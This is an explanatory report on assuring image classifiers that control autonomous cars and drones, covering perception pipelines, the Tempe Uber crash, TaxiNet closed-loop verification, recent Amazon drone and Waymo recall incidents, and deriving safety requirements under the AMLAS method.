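# Assurance requirements for image classifiers that control autonomous vehicles and drones, and what explanation-based checks contribute

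## How a classifier's output reaches the controls

An image classifier is a learned model that assigns labels such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "open water" to data from a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) or a radar. Self-driving cars, cars with driver assistance, autonomous drones and mobile robots all use such models. Other software on board turns the labels into steering, braking or descent, so a wrong label can cause a wrong manoeuvre. Assurance means showing that such manoeuvres will be rare enough, and their consequences mild enough, for people to accept the machine.

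Assurance work usually ends in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) add in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* that the argument must be auditable. The evidence could include an explanation, meaning a statement, map or example that identifies what in the input or the model produced an output. A common kind is a heatmap over a photograph, marking the pixels that raised the score for "pedestrian". The ISO definition of explainability, reproduced in the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), requires the important factors behind a result to be expressed in a form that people can understand. An explanation therefore has to identify the real factors as well as be understandable.

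### From pixels to a label

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street at dusk when a woman steps out from behind a parked van 40 metres ahead. If the camera takes ten frames a second, the car covers about 1.4 metres between frames. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 26 metres, or about nineteen frames, for everything that has to happen before the brakes take effect.

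Each frame is a grid of numbers, typically three per pixel for red, green and blue. A neural network passes the grid through a series of layers. In a common design, each layer computes weighted sums of neighbouring values, sets negative results to zero and passes the output on. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later layers to larger arrangements such as a pair of legs. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on images that people have labelled.

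In an object detector, the network outputs boxes that may contain something (detection) and, for each box, one raw score $z_k$ per label (classification). A standard formula, the softmax, turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the box around the woman gets raw scores of 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "background". The formula converts these to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the largest is the confidence score. The formula doesn't guarantee that 67 of every 100 boxes with a score of 0.67 for "pedestrian" contain one, even though the score looks like a probability. Because the converted scores must add up to one, an overturned trailer also gets scores that total one, even if no label on the list fits it.

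Engineers then set a threshold and discard any output that scores below it. The woman stays in the output at a threshold of 0.5 but is discarded at 0.7, which would be a false negative because the classifier fails to report a person who is there. A false positive is a report of something that isn't there, such as a "pedestrian" where there is only a shadow or a poster. Lowering the threshold makes false negatives less likely but false positives more likely. False positives can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for a poster may be hit by a lorry behind it. If the classifier labels the woman "cyclist", it produces a false negative for "pedestrian" and a false positive for "cyclist".

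### What each sensor adds

Cameras, lidar and radar measure different physical quantities, so their data go wrong in different ways.

| Sensor | What it measures | Labelling errors it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour at each pixel; distance only by inference | Missed people in darkness, glare or against a similar background; a figure printed on a bus labelled "pedestrian" |
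| Lidar | Return time of laser pulses, hence the distance to points on surfaces | Too few points on a distant or dark object to tell a person from a post; spray or exhaust labelled as a solid obstacle |
| Radar | Delay and frequency shift of radio waves, hence distance and speed towards or away from the sensor | Two neighbouring objects merged into one; a strong echo from a metal plate labelled "vehicle"; a weak echo from a person lost in the background |

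Companies disagree about whether a vehicle needs all three. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, claims in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that safe driverless operation at scale requires the combination. It bases this claim on its own mileage and offers no comparison with a camera-only fleet. By contrast, Volkswagen's ID.UNYX 08, in production in China since March 2026, has a driver assistant that uses only cameras, according to Centrum.cz's *Volkswagen nechává digitální mozek aut pro Čínu dodávat Xpeng* (2026).

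### From a label to the brake

A car with several sensors then fuses their data. The software projects the lidar points into the camera image, collects those that fall inside the woman's box, and looks for a radar echo on the same bearing. The result is an object with a position, a size, a speed and a label. If the camera classifier fails, the software may still keep a person-sized cluster of lidar points as an "unknown obstacle", and the car can brake for it.

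Tracking links the object from frame to frame. Many trackers wait for several detections in a row before they accept an object. This suppresses false positives, but the vehicle travels about four metres during a three-frame wait. Engineers call everything up to and including tracking the perception system. Prediction then estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds, which depends heavily on its label. A pedestrian can stop or turn within a step, while a cyclist tends to carry on, so a wrong label can spoil the forecast even when the position is exact. The planner compares possible trajectories for collision risk, legality and comfort and selects one. The controller converts it into brake pressure and steering angle.

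When the car brakes, its nose dips, the camera tilts and the woman grows more slowly in the image. In this closed-loop operation, the classifier's output changes the vehicle's motion and therefore the next image. The nineteen frames are also not independent chances to recognise her, because a condition that makes her hard to see in the first frame, such as a dark coat against a dark van, is still present in the second.

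*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence, "sense-understand-decide-act", as the general pattern for self-driving cars, drones, underwater vehicles and industrial and home robots. A delivery drone choosing a landing site might point a camera downwards and run a classifier that labels every pixel as grass, roof, water, road or person. Lidar or a pair of cameras measures the slope and roughness of the ground. The software rejects patches that are too small, too steep or too close to people, tracks the rest over several frames, and sends the best one to the planner. As the drone descends, the camera covers less ground in more detail, so a child who is a few pixels wide at 60 metres may not be recognisable until 15 metres. A car can often stop when its software is uncertain, but a drone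 can hover only as long as its battery lasts, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover at all.

Ground robots in warehouses or on pavements are usually slow and can stop almost at once, so a false positive does little harm. But they also work within arm's reach of people, which leaves little distance to correct a false negative.

### Who must catch an error

The consequences of a missed pedestrian depend on who or what can catch the classifier's error. With driver assistance, such as lane keeping, a human drives with the system's help, and the International Transport Forum stresses that the driver stays fully responsible throughout the trip. With supervised automation, the system does most or all of the driving, but a person must watch and step in when needed. In driverless operation, nobody in the vehicle has that duty, so only another part of the system can catch the error.

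The usual numbered levels, from the standards body SAE International, do not match these divisions exactly. Level 2 covers both lane keeping with speed control and systems that drive from door to door while a driver supervises. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4 the vehicle needs no human driver within its operating domain, the stated conditions (place, weather, light, traffic, speed, altitude) in which the system may operate. Level 5 drops that restriction.

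Most exposure today is at level 2. *渗透率冲到70%！中国智驾真把欧洲车企卷傻了* (雷科技, 2026) reports that an official of China's industry ministry put the share of passenger cars with level 2 functions at 70.5% for 2026 so far.

What happens after a classifier misses a pedestrian can depend on whether a person is there to catch the mistake, and this varies across Tesla's vehicles. The company's release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe one vision encoder (the part of the network that processes images) shared between customers' cars, its robotaxis and its humanoid robot. In a customer's car the owner must catch a mistake, and UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the earliest date for a change, in designated zones only. In the San Francisco Bay Area a safety monitor rides in the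 robotaxi, while in Austin there is no monitor in the car, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). A human supervisor does not always prevent a crash, however. The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a safety operator on board.

For this reason engineers start from the hazard, a state of the vehicle that can lead to harm, such as failing to brake for a person, rather than from the labelling error. It is also why reliability differs from safety. Reliability is how consistently a component does its specified job, while safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm and is a property of the whole vehicle in its surroundings. A classifier that labels every traffic cone "bollard" is unreliable but may be harmless. If a classifier finds 99.9% of pedestrians but nearly all the people it misses use wheelchairs, it is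 dangerous despite being reliable on average. Troubitsyna and colleagues even call a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction in terms.

### Systems with no label to inspect

In the pipeline above, an engineer can read off an output such as "pedestrian, 0.67", but many recent systems have no point at which this is possible. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) contrasts the modular pipeline, whose parts engineers develop separately, with vision-action models that map sensor data directly to control commands or a trajectory. Vision-action models avoid the build-up of errors from module to module, but according to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), they offer no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning. Tesla knew of this drawback when it gave up separate modules. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company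 had once kept them because they were "so much easier to debug", a remark quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) add text. They join a model that handles both images and language to a component that produces movements, and some of them write out reasons for a manoeuvre. Alpamayo, an open model family from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is among the best documented. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it works. The language part receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and generates a "Chain-of-Causation", a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory. In training, the developers blend a recorded driving action $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

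$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and teach the network to output the direction from noise to action, $a - \epsilon$. On the road it starts from pure noise and follows the learned direction until a trajectory remains.

No step in this procedure has to produce a label, and the written reasons are not a substitute for one. The action expert uses the language part's stored internal values for the whole sequence, including the images and prompt as well as the text, so the trajectory can depend on something in the image that the text never mentions. NVIDIA's developers trained the model to make its reasoning and actions agree, and *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised their consistency by 37%.

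Alpamayo is mainly a development tool, but cars with related designs are on the road. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA on 22 September 2026. Company descriptions rarely make clear whether such systems still produce a list of objects internally.

Other deployed systems are hybrids. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a level 2 car, runs an end-to-end network alongside what NVIDIA calls a parallel classical safety stack. Waymo's network has separate components but is trained end to end, so error signals from driving decisions adjust every part of it. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder that generates trajectories. *ML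 at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same arrangement. Engineers can compare the encoder's objects with what was in the street, and another onboard layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

Waymo's encoder passes "rich embeddings" (long lists of learned numbers) to the decoder along with the objects, so a correct label does not show that the decoder relied on it. Waymo also says that objects are among the representations that make its onboard validation possible. To the extent that this validation uses the same object list as the planner, it will also miss any pedestrian left off that list.

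The word "classifier" fits some of these systems better than others. Waymo's encoder has an object output, so a requirement on labels can apply to it as written. For a network that goes straight from images to a trajectory, the nearest equivalent is a requirement on behaviour, such as that the car must slow for a person at a given distance in a given light. Developers can also train an additional output that reports pedestrians, or put questions to the network's language part if it has one. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, the 34-billion-parameter version, can answer such questions. A correct answer shows that the information was available somewhere in the network, but not that the braking depended on it.

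## When a wrong label becomes a hazard

In March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car approached at about 72 km/h and detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It tracked her until it hit her but never labelled her a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

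### What each relabelling did in Tempe

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
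| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the goal it assumed for objects with that label and the positions where it had already seen the object. Whenever the label changed, it discarded those positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object, and usually predicted that she would stay still. At 3.9 seconds before impact, and again at 2.5, it had kept the same label long enough to record a short history. But it had labelled her first a vehicle and then a bicycle, which normally travel along their lane, so it predicted that she would too. The software assumed no goal for objects labelled "other" or for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could predict that a pedestrian would cross from their observed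 speed as long as it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even within the software's braking limits.

Several of the faults lay outside the classifier. A tracking rule discarded the history, and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it then suppressed braking for one second because Uber feared that false alarms would set off violent manoeuvres. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, although the police calculated that the car could manage about 9 on that road. The software also would not brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision it could not avoid, and Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.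 The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

The classifier gave the wrong label every time, though it correctly reported an object almost throughout. A per-image score of either kind doesn't capture the alternation between labels, which was dangerous because the tracker discarded the object's history when its label changed. Uber later changed the tracker to keep that history. That change alone would probably have made the same wrong labels less dangerous, without making the classifier more accurate. Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported.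 This is the company's own reconstruction and covers several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much the classifier contributed to the crash.

### Ten misses in a row

A hypothetical classifier misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. At ten frames a second, ten misses in a row leave the pedestrian undetected for one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. For the same 95% accuracy per image, the probability of ten misses in a row depends on whether the frames are independent. If they are, it is $0.05^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If whatever causes the first miss also causes the other nine, it is 0.05, or 1 in 20.

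Real frames lie between these figures because the causes of a miss last for different lengths of time. Some, like the dark coat in the earlier example, last for the whole encounter. Others, such as sensor noise, a passing wiper blade or the moment in a stride when the legs overlap, last only a frame or two. The image also changes as the car approaches, because the person fills more pixels.

A slightly more realistic version of the example shows how much this matters. Suppose that one pedestrian in 20 is hard to see and the classifier misses that person in 80% of frames, while it misses everyone else in about 1%. The average is still 5%. The probability of ten misses in a row is now

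$$0.05 \times 0.8^{10} + 0.95 \times 0.0105^{10} \approx 0.005,$$

or about 1 in 190, and practically all of it comes from the first term. If engineers halve the miss rate for the easy pedestrians, the average improves from 5% to 4.5% and the 1 in 190 does not move. If they halve it for the hard ones instead, to 40%, the average falls to 3% and the probability of a one-second gap drops by a factor of about a thousand, to 1 in 190,000. For the same reason a test has to count separate encounters, since a thousand frames of one pedestrian are not a thousand trials.

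Simulation supports the emphasis on gaps in detection. In the car-following tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the share of runs without a collision rose with the frequency of detection up to about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the intervals without detection had a much larger effect than the frequency. The 75% threshold comes from one simulated manoeuvre and one driving program, and a child running into the road would leave far less margin for missed detections than a vehicle ahead in the same lane.

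*The missing link* (2021) deals with the same problem inside a safety case. The hazard arises from a sequence of errors, but the component produces its errors one frame at a time, so the argument needs an explicit formula linking the two. In the paper's example, a car repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, so it misjudges that vehicle's speed and turns left in front of it. The formula can vary with conditions. Rain, for example, may disturb many frames in a row where clear weather would disturb only one. A developer who applies the clear-weather formula everywhere will underestimate the risk in rain.

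### TaxiNet and the closed loop

Counting consecutive misses still doesn't account for how each output affects the next image. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) included this effect in their analysis of TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway.

From each camera image TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The researchers sorted the distances into five bands (the centre and two on each side) and the angles into three, which turned the network into a classifier. They ran it on 11,108 images with known answers and counted how often each true state led to each reported one. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix. With the aircraft heading straight, for instance, TaxiNet reported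 "straight" in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%. Dividing every row by its total gives a set of probabilities:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

These probabilities, with a similar set for position, then replace the camera and the network in a model of the whole system. The model draws a reported position and heading at random from the row for the true state. A simple controller responds by steering left, right or straight on, the aircraft moves to a new true state, and the cycle repeats. A model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of states, computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, defined as going more than 8 metres from the centre line, or turns more than 35 degrees away from that line.

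The shortest way off the taxiway takes three moves, few enough to follow by hand with the published probabilities. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. With probability 0.266 it turns right by mistake, mostly because TaxiNet reports "left" and the controller corrects an error that isn't there. Now right of centre and pointing right, it carries on instead of turning back with probability 0.199, and then does so again with probability 0.172. The product,

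$$0.266 \times 0.199 \times 0.172 \approx 0.0091,$$

is a chance of about 0.9%. The matching route off the left side adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point, largely because TaxiNet recognises a left heading far more reliably than a right one.

TaxiNet classifies the position correctly in 62.4% of these images and the heading in 70.0%. The aircraft still stays on the taxiway about 99% of the time over three moves, because the controller can usually correct a wrong turn using the next image. The risk of leaving the taxiway grows as the aircraft taxis further.

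Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a runtime guard, which checks each image before the controller acts on it. The guard uses rules about neuron values in TaxiNet's last layers, derived from cases where the estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. Such rules can also explain the network's errors. If an image matches a rule, the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. On the 9,125 of the 11,108 images that the guard accepts, accuracy rises by only three to six points, to 65.8% for position and 76.0% for heading. But the three probabilities above fall to 0.237, 0.149 and 0.111, and their product, the risk over three moves, falls by more than half to about 0.4%.

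The calculation assumes that every image is an independent draw from a fixed and representative collection, which is the optimistic case in the pedestrian example. The same assumption affects estimates for the guard. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 1 in 30 million if each new image is independent. But an aircraft that takes a second picture a moment later takes it in the same light, and if the light caused the rejection, the system will abort far more often than that.

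Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured how much light matters. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark. They then computed the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line within 40 steps, for an aircraft at least 90% likely to start centred and straight:

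| Light | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% |

The pooled figure assumes that the lighting is chosen at random, bright or dark, at every step, which doesn't happen when a real aircraft taxis. It is ten times too high for a bright run and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. An operator with separate figures for bright and dark conditions could forbid taxiing in the dark, which the pooled figure gives no reason to consider. Watson and colleagues still treat the images within each lighting condition as independent, so a persistent cause other than light, such as a faded centre line, could change their numbers too.

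The size of an individual error is also a poor guide to whether it is hazardous. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports that marking TaxiNet images as failures whenever the estimate was off by more than a threshold did not reliably identify when the aircraft went off course. On some runways, the same view led to failure by day but not by night, because the lit lamps along the centre line helped TaxiNet find its position.

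### Which errors matter

Per-image accuracy is a perception metric, which compares the classifier's output with what was in the scene. A safety metric measures what happens to the vehicle and the people around it, such as the braking needed to avoid a collision. The examples so far suggest that a labelling error becomes a hazard when it changes the vehicle's motion, or prevents a needed change, and nothing else corrects it in time.

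Under this rule many errors are harmless. Standard detection scores, as Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out, penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as a missed vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They replace the equal penalty with the braking that each error would demand. For an object at distance $R$ that isn't accelerating, with closing speed $\Delta v$ and reaction time $t_r$, the required deceleration is

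$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}.$$

In the earlier example, a woman steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With the 0.3-second reaction time, the car must brake at 2.7 metres per second squared to stop before reaching her if the classifier detects her at once. The required deceleration rises to 4.4 metres per second squared after ten missed frames and 8.9 after eighteen, which exceeds the hard braking assumed in that example. Each missed frame lowers an accuracy score by the same amount.

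On two public collections of recorded drives, Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for criticality, depending on where they set the thresholds. They warn that the method does not replace closed-loop testing. One of their cases shows why. A detector missed a vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, yet the braking demand peaked at a mild 2.4 metres per second squared, because both vehicles slowed and stopped. The recorded car slowed regardless of the detector's output, but a car controlled by that detector would have had no detected vehicle to slow down for.

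A false alarm that causes a gentle slowdown on an empty road is only uncomfortable, but one that causes hard braking with a lorry close behind is a hazard. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) separates errors that can cause collisions from those that lead only to unnecessary braking or swerving, and treats all of the second group as a matter of comfort. Kaul and colleagues score a false alarm by the speed the vehicle would lose, which is the alarm's duration multiplied by the average braking. One phantom object in their data lasted 19 seconds and required braking of at most 1.6 metres per second squared, for a score of 7.2 metres per second. A single second of braking at 7 metres per second squared scores almost the same, 7.0, though only the second is likely to cause a rear-end collision. A safety metric for false alarms therefore needs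 to include peak braking and the traffic behind as well as the total speed lost. False alarms can also cause harm indirectly, as in Tempe, where fear of them led Uber to delay braking for a real person.

A false alarm can also concern the road rather than an object. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) consider a driver assistant that permits hands-off driving only on suitable roads. If its perception software wrongly reports that the road is suitable, the driver lets go of the wheel where steering is still necessary. They rated the possible injuries as severe, even though the usual fault analysis had placed the function in the lowest category because a driver was responsible.

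Under the rule, an error is harmless if a second sensor corrects it, but the correction has to reach the controls. In Tempe, the lidar detected the woman and the software labelled her "other", which should have been enough to make the car cautious, but Uber's software ignored unknown objects unless they were directly in the car's path. Amazon's older MK27 delivery drone registered a landing only when two of three sensors agreed, and two of the sensors were simple switches on its underside, according to Futurism's *Droning On*. Amazon removed these switches from its successor, the MK30. On 16 December 2024, two MK30s on a test range in Oregon cut power to their propellers in mid-air, at 66 and 56 metres, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM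 SERVICES LLC MK30*, was a wrong altitude indication after a software update. The error was in measurement rather than image labelling, but the missing cross-check would matter in the same way for a label. The two drones failed four minutes apart, so errors can be correlated across a fleet as well as across frames.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Public documents often describe what a vehicle did without identifying which component failed. On 21 February 2025, two months after the mid-air shutdowns, Amazon staff in Oregon put a cart in an MK30's delivery area and deliberately flew another drone above it. The MK30 correctly detected the drone and descended in response, then hit the cart, made an unplanned climb and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the cause as the aircraft's "failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle". The report does not establish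 whether the software missed the cart, or registered it and gave priority to the drone above.

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on commercial flights in Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same stationary crane one after the other. The NTSB's factual account, reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), does not identify a perception failure. Amazon's ground staff had scanned the area for obstructions at 6:58 that morning, the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone struck it at 9:49. Amazon said it was confident that neither the drones nor the supporting technology was at fault, according to AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. The drones could have met their specification and the system could still have had a gap. If Amazon relied on the scan to find cranes, it may not have given any onboard system the task of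 labelling them, in which case the collisions involved no wrong label.

The clearest recent road case is Waymo's recall of 3,871 driving systems in June 2026. The software might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. Waymo's own filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says that driving at speed in such a zone raises the risk of collisions. Leggett (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction zones issue*, cites reports that the cars had failed to recognise the zones in Phoenix and San Francisco. A car can label every cone correctly but still fail to recognise that together they mark a closed zone, and scoring each object separately would not reveal that failure.

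A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,791 systems over flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi encountered an impassable stretch of water on a road with a 40 mph limit, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA (2026) says that a car with the defect may slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the software had detected something unusual ahead. It may have estimated the depth incorrectly, or estimated it correctly but planned the wrong response, and these two faults need different repairs.

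Waymo's 2025 recall over school buses is less directly related to the classifier. Its cars drove past stopped buses, which raises the risk of hitting a child, though no such collision occurred. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company stressed that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people had remained fully functional. Working sensors would have helped the car brake for a child in the road, but they do not show whether the software recognised the bus's signal to stop.

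## Turning hazards into requirements on the classifier

A hazard analysis produces statements such as "the car must brake in time for a person in its path". The engineers who train the classifier need a safety requirement, which is a checkable condition on the classifier that follows from the hazard. A good requirement is one that a classifier could fail in a test, and meeting it helps prevent the hazard. Several published requirements lack one of these properties.

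### Why nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

A programmer can completely specify a speed limiter with a rule that cuts the throttle above 130 km/h, but no such rule exists for identifying a pedestrian from pixel values. A woman crossing the road produces different values in every frame, and a poster of her can produce nearly the same ones. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls "pedestrian" an emergent phenomenon from the perspective of pixels, because nobody can easily deduce the concept from the values alone.

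Developers therefore use examples to specify what counts as a pedestrian. They collect images, people draw boxes around the pedestrians, and training adjusts the network until its boxes resemble the ones people drew. The labelled images become an implicit specification, which includes every decision the labellers made. Unless the developers set rules for unclear cases, each labeller decides whether a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, a cyclist or both, and how to label a child in a pram or a worker visible only from the waist up in a manhole.

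*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. It traces the gap to three causes: surroundings that are too complex and changeable to describe in full, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from human judgement to the system. Machine learning needs no written rule, but the paper argues that this only moves the difficulty from writing down the intended behaviour to showing that the learned behaviour matches it. Specifying only the average accuracy would not rule out the behaviour in the paper's example. A classifier gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian, but in the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

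The gap shrinks if the job shrinks. Developers can restrict a driverless car to a mapped district, or add other sensors so that less depends on the learned component, at the cost of a less useful or more expensive vehicle. For the job that remains, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* expresses safety as a contract. Whenever an input $i$ meets the assumptions $A$, the output $M(i)$ of the model should meet the guarantee $G$, with at least an acceptable probability $AC$:

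$$\Pr\big(G(i, M(i)) \mid A(i)\big) \ge AC.$$

The assumptions might be daylight and a clean lens, and the guarantee might be that the model locates objects to within 20 centimetres. The probability that the guarantee holds depends on how often each kind of input occurs on the road, which nobody knows exactly.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from the controller instead. Widely used detectors come with no specification of their errors, so the researchers take a controller that would be safe with perfect perception and look for a correction to the detector's output that keeps the system safe despite those errors. They use a "perception contract", a bound associated with the perception component. Their example is a simulated car that follows another vehicle in different weather. This approach avoids defining a vehicle in pixels, but someone still has to show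 that the contract holds in real rain.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) includes an early attempt to replace "identify pedestrians" with a checkable requirement. It requires that no box the model produces be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A test can show that a model violates this requirement, but a model that never produces a box satisfies it, so it has to be combined with a limit on missed pedestrians.

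### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on a stop-sign detector. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, uses the same example to illustrate a recent document on AI in road vehicles. Hawkins worked on both publications, so the second is not independent support for the first.

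| Stage | What the developers must produce | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the component, the vehicle and its surroundings; safety requirements that mention no machine-learning metric | Detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements in machine-learning terms; evidence that they preserve the original intent | A detection score of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
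| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; separate sets for development, internal testing and verification; a log and validation results | About 52,000 images from German roads, for a car in the UK |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | A standard detector that starts from the weights of a truck's network |
| 5. Verification | Results on images that played no part in development; a justification of those images; mathematical proofs where feasible | Extra images that combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs |
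| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about hardware and surroundings; integration tests; arrangements for monitoring | Repeat the tests after compressing the network for the car's computer |

Each stage also produces its own part of the safety argument. The stages form a loop, so if the detector fails in fog during verification, the developers may have to go back to revise the robustness requirement in stage 2 and collect more foggy images in stage 3. People outside the development team should assemble the verification images and deliberately look for difficult ones.

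AMLAS requires extensive documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through all 34 of the required documents and other items for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system for rural roads. SMIRK runs only in simulation, and its developers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so it doesn't directly fit the vision-language-action models that turn images into a trajectory.

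### From a missed stop sign to a detection score

The hazard in the York example is a car that enters a junction at speed because it missed the stop sign. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance gives an acceptable probability of missing any one of them. The camera photographs each sign many times, so the frame rate and the decision software determine how many detections the car needs. Its top speed and its worst braking performance determine how far away they have to begin. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements on the detector:

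- It must detect any stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a car covers 80 metres in about 58 frames, so the first requirement allows about three missed frames per sign, which is probably harmless. But Hawkins writes "stop signs" where Paterson and colleagues write "any stop sign", and a tester could take Hawkins's wording to mean all frames of all signs together. A detector would then pass if it found nineteen of twenty signs in every frame and never found the twentieth, even though missing a sign entirely is the hazard the requirement should prevent.

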